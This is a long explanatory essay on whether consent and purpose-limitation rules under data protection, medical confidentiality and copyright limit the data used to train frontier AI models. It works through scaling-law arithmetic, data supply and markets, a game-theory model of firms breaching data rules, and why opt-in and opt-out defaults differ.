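# Can consent-based data governance constrain the scaling of AI training data?

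## What do consent and purpose rules require of someone who wants training data?

Consent-based data governance loosely refers to laws and institutional rules that let someone use data only with permission, or only for the purpose the collector stated at the start. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) recount in *Can AI be Consentful?* that a 1973 US government report already set out principles against reusing people's data without their consent. Consent and purpose rules now matter to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because these companies compete partly on data, most of which other people produced for other purposes.

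A language model starts as a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that are not yet set to useful values. In pre-training, a program feeds the model an enormous amount of text piece by piece, checks its prediction of each next piece, and adjusts the parameters to make the next prediction slightly better. Most of the text comes from web pages, books and computer code. Later training uses far less data, chosen more carefully, including worked answers by specialists, ratings of the model's replies, and records from a field such as medicine. Once people use the product, their conversations can become training data for the next round. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), divides the process in roughly this way. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, objected that the scheme is too simple to show how each stage meets data protection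 law. The scheme is still detailed enough to show that the question of permission can come up several times for one model.

Suppose a woman in a small English town sees her GP about a rare disease, and the GP writes a note. Some years later, a developer wants to use that note and several million others to train a model that answers medical questions. Nobody mentioned this possible use to her when she saw the GP.

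### Consent, purpose and the grounds that need no consent

The EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, applies to personal data, meaning data about an identifiable living person. The UK kept it, with changes, after leaving the EU. The GDPR requires the developer to have both a lawful ground for using the note and a purpose compatible with the one for which the GP wrote it.

Consent, the best-known ground, is permission that a person gives freely for a stated use and can withdraw. Under the GDPR, the woman must take a clear step to agree, and the developer must keep the request separate from other matters, word it plainly and be able to prove that she agreed. If a clinic treated her only on condition that she agreed to AI training, her consent would probably not count as free. The use must also be specific, which fits general-purpose models badly. Pistilli and Trevelin give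 the example of a voice actor who agrees to be recorded for audiobook narration. A model trained on those recordings could also imitate the actor making political endorsements.

Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, but whatever the developer lawfully did before she withdrew stays lawful. Withdrawal is also technically difficult to carry out, because a finished model holds no separate copy of her note to delete, only parameters that the note helped to set. Pistilli and Trevelin argue that removing her influence would mean retraining the whole model, and that developers therefore very likely fail to honour withdrawal in practice.

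Consent of this kind is opt-in, so the developer may use the note only if she agrees. Under an opt-out rule, the developer may use it unless she objects, even if she never opens the letter.

Purpose limitation is the rule that someone who collects personal data for one stated purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. Any use other than the original one is a secondary use, and training on the GP's note is a plain case. Secondary use is not unlawful in itself. Where the person has not consented to the new use and no specific law provides for it, the GDPR directs the data holder to consider, among other things:

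- the link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context in which the holder collected the data
- how sensitive the data are
- the possible consequences for the person
- the safeguards in place

These factors carry no fixed weights, so lawyers could disagree about the note. Training a tool to spot her disease earlier has some link to the reason she saw the doctor, while training a general chatbot has hardly any. She spoke in confidence about her health, and a model that repeated the details to a stranger could do her real harm. Replacing her name with a code helps the developer's case a little. The ICO thinks people are unlikely to reasonably expect developers to build generative AI from their data, according to the law firm summary in Edwin Coe's *The Law and AI*.

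The GDPR makes one wide exception for scientific research, which it treats as compatible with the purpose the data was originally collected for, provided the researcher adopts safeguards. Whether a company may reuse data for training can therefore depend on whether the training run counts as research.

Even a compatible purpose needs a lawful ground, and the GDPR lists six: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and legitimate interest. Legitimate interest lets an organisation use personal data without consent when it has a genuine interest, needs the data to pursue it, and the person's own interests and rights do not outweigh it. The organisation does this weighing itself, though a regulator or court can later disagree. This ground matters most for AI because the ICO has concluded that nobody scraping personal data from the web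 for training can realistically use another, as HCR Law's *ICO guidance on generative AI* reports.

Passing the legitimate interest test would not be enough to let a company use the GP's note. The GDPR bans the use of health data except in listed cases, and legitimate interest is not one of them. The exceptions include explicit consent, the provision of care, research that rests on a specific law, and information that the person has "manifestly made public".

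Where a developer can choose its legal ground for using data, consent restricts it most. The ICO says that no ground is better than another, but its *A guide to lawful basis* warns organisations that they usually cannot switch from consent to another ground later. Consent also makes reuse harder. UK law gained new rules on compatible purposes in 2025, and the law firm RPC, in *ICO publishes updated purpose limitation guidance* (2026), counts six routes to lawful reuse for data that an organisation did not collect on consent. Another law firm, Freeths, says in *Purpose limitation reimagined* that data collected on consent has narrower routes, while the reform as a whole amounts commercially to "a permission to do more". A company that asks people first therefore gets data that it can do less with and that people can take back, which gives it a reason not to ask.

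"Consent-based" is thus a slightly misleading label for most of these regimes. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights accepts "some other legitimate basis laid down by law" as an alternative to consent. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2014), a study of online advertising, describes European data protection law as allowing the use of personal data in principle, as long as whoever uses it meets certain conditions. India's 2023 act has a section on "legitimate uses" beside its section on consent, according to the outline in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026). The United States, home to most of the frontier developers, has separate laws for particular sectors and leaves much of the rest to privacy notices. In October 2026 EU governments agreed on a draft that would write legitimate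 interest into the GDPR as a ground for AI training, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) on the German news site KIberblick. The draft is a negotiating position, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027.

### When the name comes off

Removing names, addresses and other direct identifiers from data may not free a developer from these rules, because a reader can sometimes still work out whom the de-identified records describe. NHS England's *Artificial Intelligence* guidance gives the example of a local area, a rare disease and a very young age, which together may point to one patient, particularly if the case has been in the news. The woman in the small town would be almost as easy to identify.

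De-identified data falls outside data protection law only if it is anonymous. If nobody could reasonably identify her, the note is anonymous, and the developer needs neither a ground nor a compatible purpose. Otherwise the note is still personal data and everything above applies. NHS England also tells its staff to consider what other information the recipient holds. A company with a copy of much of the public web may already have the local newspaper story that names her, so it is harder to treat the note as anonymous when such a company receives it.

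EU law may become more relaxed here. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states rejected the European Commission's proposal to narrow the definition of personal data. But their draft still contains a rule on pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the person's name and someone else keeps the key. According to KIberblick, such data would not count as personal when held by a third party that cannot identify the person. The GDPR might then not apply to a developer that buys coded hospital records, though it would still apply to the hospital.

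### Three permissions that people confuse

Data protection law protects the people the data describe. A developer may also need two other kinds of permission to use training data, and these protect different people.

Under English common law, a clinician may not disclose what a patient says in confidence without legal authority, usually the patient's consent. NHS England's *Consent and confidential patient information* explains that this consent can be implied. For example, a clinician can send a patient's note to the specialist treating her without asking, because she would expect it. Data protection law does not recognise implied consent, so "consent" means different things under the two laws. NHS England tells health bodies not to rely on consent under data protection law for care or medical research. Clinicians can hardly treat anyone without keeping records, so a patient's agreement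 to record-keeping is rarely freely given.

Implied consent covers only a patient's own care. The Health Research Authority, which regulates health research in England, does not count developing or testing technology as direct care. NHS England takes the same view of training AI, because training serves future patients rather than the patient whose record is used. Developers therefore normally need explicit consent, but NHS England accepts that asking everyone is likely to be impractical at the numbers AI needs. It directs developers to "section 251 support", an approval that lifts the duty of confidentiality for a limited time. An advisory group first weighs the public interest and the need for each piece of information. Even a system that starts from consent can therefore allow training without it, although patients keep the right to ask that their information not be used.

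Some doctors use ambient scribes, AI tools that listen to an appointment and draft the record. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* treats this as part of care covered by implied consent, and a patient who objects can have the tool switched off. Training new products has separate requirements, and NHS England expects health organisations to make sure suppliers do not use patient data for anything beyond the patient's care.

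The third permission belongs to rights holders: authors and publishers through copyright, and website operators through control of access to their pages. Suppose the woman also writes about her illness on a public patients' forum. Confidentiality does not protect that post. Data protection law still applies, though the ban on using health data no longer covers what she has deliberately made public. She owns the copyright in her post, but not in the GP's note. The forum's operator can use a file called robots.txt to ask automated collectors to stay away, but Pistilli and Trevelin note that this file is not legally binding. If a journalist then writes about her, the newspaper can license the article to a developer without asking her, but the licence does not determine her rights over the personal data in it.

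| Permission | Whom it protects | Training data it reaches | How use can go ahead without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's (data protection) | Any identifiable living person | Web pages, posts, user conversations and records, so far as they concern identifiable people | Legitimate interest, public task and the other grounds |
| A patient's (medical confidentiality) | Anyone who confided in a clinician, even after death | Care records, including notes that AI tools draft | Section 251 support, a legal requirement, an overriding public interest |
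| A rights holder's (copyright and website access) | Authors, publishers and site operators | Books, articles, images, code and web pages, whoever they are about | Copyright exceptions; ignoring a robots.txt request |

A single document can need all three. For example, a hospital that publishes a case report about the woman needs her permission as a patient, holds personal data about her if a reader could recognise her, and has to settle with the journal who may copy the text.

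### When a rule constrains a developer

A permission rule constrains a developer only if the developer ends up with less data than it otherwise would, or with data that arrives later, costs more or is of a different kind. With the GP's notes, refusals might shrink the collection, and an application for section 251 support might delay it. Lawyers, staff to strip out identifiers and payments to hospitals might make it more expensive. Or the developer might instead use textbooks, another country's records or synthetic data, which is artificial data made to resemble real data. NHS England mentions synthetic data for the early stages of training, but says its use in the health service is in its infancy.

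Whether a developer complied with a rule is separate from whether the rule limited its data. A company can publish a long privacy notice, document its legitimate interest, and remove everyone who objects. If only a few people object, it has complied fully and holds almost exactly the data it would have held without the rule. Consent can have just as little effect, since, as Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out, many people click "I agree" to whatever a website shows them. A rule can also limit data even when a developer breaks it. If a hospital refuses a developer ten million records and the developer then illegally copies a thousand, the developer has breached the rule, but the rule has still kept most of the records out of the model.

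A rule can also do good without limiting how much data developers train on. The duty to keep data secure, for example, protects patients from thieves but doesn't shrink the developer's training set. A ban on data that no developer wanted is easy to obey because it doesn't change what developers collect.

The comparison this test requires is hard to make because developers seldom publish what they would have collected under other rules. The evidence has to be indirect: what data companies held before and after a rule took effect, what they do in countries with and without it, which projects they delayed or dropped, and what they began to pay for data they used to take for free.

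## Why do AI developers keep seeking more data?

How well a permission rule holds depends partly on how badly developers want the data it covers. For several years, they could judge the value of more text with unusual precision, because a model's errors seemed to fall at a predictable rate as its training text grew. Since then, researchers have corrected the best-known formula, developers have used up much of the text that anyone could copy, and money has started going to other kinds of data.

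### What a doubling of data buys

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and its training data. The field calls it the Chinchilla formula, after the model they built to test it, and it appears in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) as:

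loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, short pieces of text that average about 0.8 of an English word. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training set became. The other letters are constants the researchers fitted to their results.

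The published value of β was about 0.28, so doubling the data multiplies the last term, B/D^β, by 2^−0.28, or about 0.82. Each doubling therefore cuts the term by about 18%, and a developer needs about twelve times the data to halve it.

The Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. With the original constants, the formula predicts a total loss of about 1.92, of which the data term accounts for about 0.14. Doubling the text would lower the total loss by about 0.026, or just over 1%. But most of the 1.92 is E, which no developer can reduce, and doubling the text would remove about 11% of the rest.

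The same arithmetic applies when data is removed. If the owners of a tenth of the text refused permission, the data term would rise by about 3% and the total loss by about 0.2%, which a developer would hardly notice.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) showed how to divide a fixed computing budget between model size and training data. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, and the best split was to increase parameters and tokens together, at about 20 tokens per parameter. A developer with four times the computing power would therefore double both the size of the model and the amount of training text, which is why companies that buy more chips also want more data.

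Later researchers found mistakes in the formula, but their corrections did not change its main advice. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at the research institute Epoch AI reconstructed 240 of the original results from the colours of a published chart. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, and that the paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which was enough to distort its predictions. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself had 20. The new fit gave a β of 0.366 and a best ratio of about 20. With the new constants, doubling the data cuts the data term by 22%, but that term is smaller than in the original formula, so the gain is still about 11% of the reducible loss. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that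 the 2022 paper's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but the 20-to-1 ratio still held.

Predictions for much larger models are less reliable. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) refitted the formula to four published sets of training runs and looked for other constants that matched the results at least as well as the standard fit. When these fits were projected to about 300 times the largest run, their estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. A revised formula in *Skaling* (2026) mostly predicts unseen runs better. On one set of runs it more than halved the error for larger amounts of data, but it hardly helped with the most distant runs. Developers have good reason to expect that more text will help, but much weaker grounds for forecasting exactly how much.

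In practice, developers want more text than the ratio recommends. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. A company with millions of users also pays each time the model answers, and a smaller model costs less to run. So developers "overtrain" small models, giving them far more text than the ratio calls for. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, also at Epoch AI, estimate in *Will we run out of data?* (2024) that Meta overtrained Llama 3 70B by a factor of ten, and that a factor of up to 100 could maximise profit.

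### How much public text is left

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the usable stock of public human-written text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate accounts for text quality and for training on the same text several times. If 2024 trends continued, developers would reach the point of training on the whole stock between 2026 and 2032. The projected date was 2027 with fivefold overtraining and 2025 with hundredfold overtraining.

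In 2022 the same group expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. They postponed that date after other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages could beat curated collections of books and papers, which made the estimated stock about five times larger. Training on the same text repeatedly increased the effective stock by another factor of two to five. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) had applied the Chinchilla formula to repeated text and showed that models could train on the same text several times without learning much less from it.

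Elon Musk has said that developers have exhausted all human data for AI training, and OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever has similarly spoken of "peak data". Outsiders cannot check these claims because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the size of their training sets, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Running out of new data would not stop progress at once. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that a developer with a fixed 300 trillion tokens could keep enlarging the model, and gain the equivalent of up to a hundred times more computing power before the benefit levelled off.

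In *No, AI hasn't run out of data*, OpenMined, a non-profit that builds tools for analysing private data, points out that developers have built almost all AI models on the public web. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) estimates that models have used less than 0.01% of the world's data, and that most of the rest sits in company databases, behind logins and in specialist collections. Much of that data would teach a language model nothing, so the figure is only a loose guide to how much useful data remains. Still, text that anyone can copy has run short, and what remains is largely data that somebody has to release, such as a GP's notes.

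In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues left private messages out of their estimate of available training data, partly because they thought legal problems made large-scale use unlikely. Their forecast therefore assumes that permission rules will limit that use.

### What developers seek instead

User interactions are the cheapest new source of data for a company that already has users. *Layered Data, Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) describes a loop in which people use a product, the company learns from what they do, and the better product attracts more people. Rivals cannot buy this data, because it comes from a service they do not run. Companies usually claim the right to it in their terms of service.

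AI developers also pay specialists to produce data. Mercor, an American firm founded in 2023, hires lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers to write and grade answers for them. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, up 70% on a year earlier, and about 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models, which are large, general-purpose models. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, takes these figures from a financial document that The Information obtained. Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to the contractors. In November it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), argues in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that demand for specialist knowledge compounds as models improve. He has a commercial interest in that claim, but his customers' spending is consistent with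 it.

Developers also buy practice tasks for agents, which are models that carry out multi-step work in software. The supplier builds a simulated workplace, sets a task in it, and writes a program called a verifier that checks whether the agent succeeded. The agent tries repeatedly and learns from the scores. In July 2026, Mercor bought Deeptune, a company that builds these environments. Records of real people at work serve a similar purpose. According to 虎嗅's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, one record of a user's actions in an app can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440). A complete record of a piece of office work sells for about 10,000 yuan. An acquaintance at the Chinese developer DeepSeek advised one app founder to stop making products and sell data instead.

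Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list published prices for licensed archives, including more than $250 million over five years from OpenAI to News Corp, $60 million a year from Google to Reddit, and $5,000 a title for HarperCollins books. Only 7 of the 24 large deals they examined paid the original creators.

Synthetic data seems to be the only source that needs nobody's permission, but so far it only partly replaces human text. Stanford HAI finds no definitive evidence that it can make up for a shortage of real data in pre-training, where mixing the two speeds up learning but does not improve the final model. It works well in later training. Snorkel AI, which generates data from rules written by experts, reached a valuation above $3.5 billion in 2026 after its revenue grew eighteenfold, according to *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026).

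These sums are still small beside the cost of computing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Mercor's total sales were running at about $2 billion a year in June. The six largest Chinese developers together spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes estimate cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. Villalobos and colleagues expected spending on data to overtake spending on computing if data became the bottleneck, but it remains far lower. One explanation is that data is not yet the bottleneck. Another is that these figures exclude the largest sources, since developers took most of their web text and user conversations without paying. Either way, a rule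 that only doubled the price of data would add little to a leading developer's costs.

### Does closing one source reduce the total?

The Chinchilla formula counts tokens regardless of their source. By this measure, a developer who lost one source could replace it with the same number of tokens from elsewhere. This is roughly true for general text. Filtered web pages turned out to be a good substitute for books and papers, so a publisher who refuses permission may have little effect on the developer. Radsch cites work arguing that many data sources are replaceable, but she doubts that this settles the matter, because different kinds of data serve different purposes in a model.

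The recent growth in licensing looks like demand moving from one source to another. Radsch writes that as website owners contested free copying, developers turned to contracts with publishers and platforms. A consent requirement then constrains developers by making them pay for data they used to take for free, but it doesn't necessarily reduce how much they get.

Specialised data is harder to replace. Several million GP notes contain information about how a rare disease first appears that no quantity of web pages can supply. But a developer can often manage with fewer real records. 姚 describes how Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer centre, worked with Snorkel AI on a tool that picks out patients with a particular type of tumour. Experts wrote eight rules for classifying records and refined them against 3,200 records that specialists had labelled by hand. The tool was 93% accurate.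 If a hospital refuses a developer ten million records, the developer may therefore seek a few thousand instead, which reduces the data it uses but makes permission easier to get.

Restricting legitimate sources of data can also push developers toward worse ones. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that a buyer cannot tell from a dataset whether the people in it agreed to its use, and a seller who lets the buyer inspect everything has already handed over the data. 虎嗅's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) reports that some Chinese suppliers stole data or kept copies of data that passed through their systems. Others passed one order down a chain of subcontractors and padded the result until 95% of it was filler. Rules that send developers to such sellers change where the data comes from without protecting the people in it.

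### Two firms and one rule

Suppose two developers face the same permission rule. Each can comply or breach it by taking the data without permission. The payoffs below are invented and stand for everything a firm cares about, including profit, reputation and legal risk.

| | Firm B complies | Firm B breaches |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A complies** | 3 each | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **Firm A breaches** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | 2 each |

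Firm A doesn't know what Firm B will do, but it does better by breaching either way. If B complies, A gets 4 by breaching and 3 by complying. If B breaches, A gets 2 by breaching and 1 by complying. B reasons the same way, so both breach and get 2 each, although both would have got 3 if they had complied. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Data fits the dilemma because it is non-rival, meaning that one firm's use does not use it up. Unlike a fishing crew that leaves some cod in the sea to breed, a developer that leaves a patients' forum alone conserves nothing, and its rival can still copy every post. Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, list non-rivalry among the properties that make data hard to govern, along with the ease of copying it and the difficulty of keeping others out. If both firms breach, neither has an edge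 because they hold the same posts. Both also face lawsuits, angry users and websites that start to lock their pages, so the payoff is 2 rather than 3.

An expected penalty of more than 1 makes complying the better choice whatever the rival does, because breaching then leaves a firm with less than 3 against a rival that complies and less than 1 against a rival that breaches. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught, so if regulators catch one breach in ten, the penalty has to be worth more than 10 points. Such low odds of getting caught are plausible, because a developer can hold data on ordinary hard drives, whereas computing power needs large buildings that inspectors can find. Real fines and damages would have to be compared with this kind of threshold. Both firms do better when the penalty deters breaches, so a firm can breach a weak rule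 and still sincerely want a strict one for everybody.

The one-point gap is also an assumption, and its size depends on the data. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, 10% more general text lowers the loss by less than 1%, so a developer that already has trillions of tokens gains little from using the posts of people who refused consent. A modest penalty might be enough to deter it. But a large collection of medical notes that no rival holds could be worth many points.

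### Where real competition differs

Real developers face this choice repeatedly, which can make restraint rational even without a regulator. Suppose each firm complies until the other breaches, then breaches for good. A firm that breaches first gains one point now but gets 2 points instead of 3 in every later round. Complying is rational if each round counts for at least half as much as the one before. But this only works if each firm can see what the other is doing, and developers have stopped publishing even the size of their training sets. It also fails if a firm thinks the next model will decide the race, because later rounds then hardly count.

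Reputation is another possible check, but the evidence for it is weak. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) focuses on Mercor's loss of Meta, which stopped working with the company after hackers got in through one of its suppliers in March 2026. Mercor's revenue still grew 70% in that half-year, and its valuation had doubled by November. A hack is not a breach of consent, but it is about as damaging as publicity gets for a company that sells data. Chinese developers do blacklist suppliers for life when tests show that their data has not improved the model, but this does not punish suppliers for taking data without permission.

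The game also treats the two firms as equals, but licensing can favour the richer one. Fifty million dollars a year for a newspaper archive is a small expense for a company that spends tens of billions on computing, but it could bankrupt a start-up. Radsch argues that licensing deals both strengthen the dominant firms and head off lawsuits. A rich developer may therefore gain from a rule that forces everyone to pay, and may prefer to comply even if nobody enforces it, so long as the rule also keeps poorer rivals out. This makes the rule more likely to hold, but by reducing the number of competitors.

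The most serious objection is that volume no longer matters much, so developers gain less by breaching restrictions on data. Stanford HAI reports that developers increasingly improve models by removing duplicates and poor text, and that a well-chosen subset often beats the full collection. Its main example is Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 and comparable results on several tests. The comparison is a little generous, since Stanford HAI's own chart for AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, gives Olmo 3 78.1% and Grok 4 92.7%. Besiroglu and colleagues also cite work in which better text lowered the optimal number of training tokens per parameter.

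All this weakens the case for copying another billion ordinary web pages much more than the case for data that shows how a doctor reaches a diagnosis or how an accountant closes the books. Developers now pay Mercor for that kind of data. Foody writes that the clearest picture of valuable work "lives inside enterprises". Enterprises, like hospitals, collect their records for other purposes, and a developer has to ask for them.

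## Why can millions of individual choices fail to limit collection?

Consent rules mostly ask each person separately, whereas a hospital can keep millions of records out of a training set by turning a developer down once. Legal scholars and economists have argued for over a decade that these individual choices have little combined effect. They argue that people cannot judge what they are agreeing to, and that a person's refusal changes less than she expects because a company can already learn much of the same information from other people's data.

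### Too many requests to judge

Daniel Solove uses the term "privacy self-management" for the usual approach, in which the law gives people rights to learn how a company will use their data and to accept or refuse, and leaves them to weigh the costs and benefits. *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (Solove, 2013) argues that people cannot do this well. Too many organisations hold data about each person for anyone to deal with them one by one. Harm often comes from combining several companies' data, so people cannot see it by looking at any single request. They also cannot weigh the costs and benefits of a use without knowing who will hold the data later and what those holders will do with it.

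People don't have time to make these choices carefully. Solove's *Murky Consent* (2024) cites a 2008 estimate that reading privacy notices would take a person about 201 hours a year, and notices have grown longer since. Simpler wording doesn't seem to help. A team led by Omri Ben-Shahar tested notices of varying simplicity and found essentially no effect on readers' understanding. Even Solove, who has studied privacy for more than 25 years, describes his own privacy decisions as wild guesses. Stricter consent rules can make matters worse. The GDPR requires a separate opt-in for each purpose, so people face more requests and give each one less thought.

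Generative models make the judgement harder. The operator of a patients' forum might notify the woman with the rare disease that it will let a developer use her posts "to train AI models". The notice would be accurate, but she would learn almost nothing from it. A list of everything the model might later write would be endless, and Pistilli and Trevelin point out that even the model's builders cannot predict it precisely. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, had already described a "transparency paradox" in online advertising, where a notice could not be both simple and faithful.

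No one can easily go back to a person who agreed to share her data and ask about a new use. Companies that deploy a model often have no access to the data that trained it, so they don't know whom to ask. Text the model writes can also end up in the training data of later models, each further from what she agreed to.

These problems weaken consent more than refusal. The woman can refuse every use without foreseeing each one, and Solove accepts that a blanket refusal is easy to carry out. Whether consent limits collection therefore depends largely on what effect a refusal has.

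### What other people's data reveals

Barocas and Nissenbaum argue that refusing to share data becomes ineffective once enough other people agree. For example, the American retailer Target wanted to know which customers were pregnant. Its analysts compared the purchases of the small number of women on its baby shower registry with everyone else's, then looked for the distinctive buying patterns among customers who had told Target nothing. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority", because a few people's disclosures expose the many who resemble them. A company needs less data from other people as the consenting group becomes more representative.

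The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen builds a theory of data law on the same observation in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021). She distinguishes a "vertical" relation, between a person and the company that collects her data, from a "horizontal" one, between that person and everyone who shares some trait with her. In her hypothetical example, Adam, a former gang member, uploads photographs of his tattoos to a website for enthusiasts and labels them as gang tattoos, hoping to help identify other members. A company trains a recognition system on the photographs, and police use it to detain Ben, who has the same tattoo. Adam agreed to share his data and approves of the result, but Ben was never asked, and refusing would not have protected him because the system needed no data from him.

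Viljoen thinks it is misleading to call Ben's trouble an externality, the economists' term for a harm that falls on someone outside a deal. A factory would get rid of its pollution if it could do so for free, but a data company would not give up the ability to draw conclusions about Ben from Adam's data, because that is what it sells. She adds that one person's data is nearly meaningless in a typical collection, so the company loses almost nothing when one person drops out.

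This argument applies to language models with some changes. Target wanted to know about particular customers, while a developer that trains on the forum mostly wants to learn how patients describe their symptoms. If 900 of 1,000 members agree, the model will learn that about as well without the other hundred. It may also infer a lot about a member who refused but later types her symptoms into a chatbot. But the argument depends on other members being like her. If she is the only member with her disease, nobody else's posts can replace hers, and her refusal does keep information out of the training data.

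### Why the price of refusing falls

If other people's data reveals most of what a company wants to know about a person, she has less reason to withhold her own, and the company can pay her less for it. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models this mathematically, with a platform that buys users' data to predict something about each of them. Each user's data provides noisy information about her and about any user whose characteristics correlate with hers. The platform values each unit of improvement in its predictions about a user at 1, and the user values the privacy she loses from that improvement at v.

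A platform has to compensate a user only for the extra information her own data gives away about her. In the simplest case of two similar users, a user who sells alone wants v/2. If both sell, each accepts

price = v(2 − ρ²)² / (2(4 − ρ²))

where ρ is the correlation between them. With no correlation, this is still v/2. With a correlation of 0.9, it drops to about 0.22v, so the platform pays 0.44v for both people's data, which is less than it would pay for one person's alone.

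The effect grows with the number of users. For n users with identical characteristics, the paper's general formula gives a price of v/(n(n + 1)) each. A hundred such users would each sell their data for about a ten-thousandth of v, and the platform would pay about a hundredth of v in total. Even users who care about privacy would accept this price, because each correctly sees that she has little left to protect.

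People can therefore sell data that they would be better off keeping. In the two-user case with a correlation of 0.9, both sell even when they value their privacy at 2.8 times what the information is worth to the platform. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the market is efficient if the data of the people who care most about privacy is unrelated to anyone else's. It fails when their data is correlated with that of people who care less, and closing the market would sometimes increase total welfare. Competition between platforms does not solve this problem.

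The model simplifies reality by assuming that users can work out how much other people's data reveals and that the platform makes each of them an offer. In practice, developers mostly copied forum posts without paying anyone. A developer that wants general patterns also has a simpler reason to pay little, since it can get them from any similar group of writers. In both cases, a person who holds out alone has hardly any bargaining power.

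### The same preferences under two defaults

In the scaling formula, the data term is B/D^β, with β at about 0.28. If individual choices reduce a developer's text to a share s of its original total, this term grows by a factor of s^−0.28.

Suppose a rule covers all the text a developer trains on, everyone wrote the same amount of it, and the size of the model stays fixed. Suppose also that 10% of people dislike AI training enough to fill in a form objecting to it, 10% like it enough to fill in a form agreeing to it, and 80% never open the letter containing the form.

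Under opt-out, the developer loses the objectors' text and keeps 90% of the total, so the data term rises by only about 3%. Under opt-in, the developer keeps only the 10% from people who agreed, and the data term rises by about 90% (0.1^−0.28 ≈ 1.9). For the Chinchilla model, the total loss would rise by 7% to 8% under opt-in, compared with a fraction of 1% under opt-out. To replace the text it lost under opt-in, the developer would have to find nine times as much as it had left.

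| Share of text the developer keeps | Rise in the data term |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 50% | 21% |
| 10% | about 90% |
| 1% | about 260% |

Both rules give people the same right to keep their writing out, and in this example people hold the same opinions under both. The difference comes entirely from how each rule treats the 80% who do nothing, so the default matters more than the right to choose. Using Epoch AI's corrected β of 0.366 makes the gap slightly wider, with rises of 4% and about 130%.

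A default works this way only if doing nothing is easy. When a website covers the page with a request until the visitor answers, tired visitors click "accept" to make it go away, and an opt-in rule can then produce nearly as many agreements as an opt-out rule. The 10% figure for opt-in is an assumption about requests sent by letter, which people can ignore.

### Why the sum overstates the effect

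No rule covers all of a developer's text. If a forum network supplies 5% of that text and only 10% of its users opt in, the developer keeps 95.5% of its original total, and the data term rises by about 1.3%. If the rule is opt-out and 10% of users object, the data term rises by about 0.1%. Opt-in has roughly ten times the effect, but a leading developer could absorb either increase. Opt-in would seriously limit general training text only if it applied to most sources at once.

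Developers could also recover part of the loss by training on the remaining text several times, though each extra pass helps less than the one before (*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, 2026).

The calculation also leaves out the content of the text. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) adds a measure of data quality to the scaling formula, partly to help developers build smaller, accurate models for specialised fields. When data is rare, as accounts of the woman's disease are, who withholds it matters more than how large a share is withheld.

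Even owners of rare data may have less leverage than they seem to. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) reports that withholding the training data for a particular capability delayed that capability by a predictable amount. Progress on the rest of the training text made up for some of the missing data, and once the data was restored, better models needed less of it to learn the skill. A group that withholds its data could therefore delay a capability, but its bargaining position would weaken as models improved. This probably holds better for skills than for facts, because general progress could teach a model to reason about symptoms but could not supply an observation recorded only in withheld medical notes.

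### Refusing together

One person's refusal changes almost nothing, but the effect is large when 90% of people refuse, so an obvious response is for people to refuse together. In a data strike, the people who supply data withhold it as a group until a company accepts their terms.

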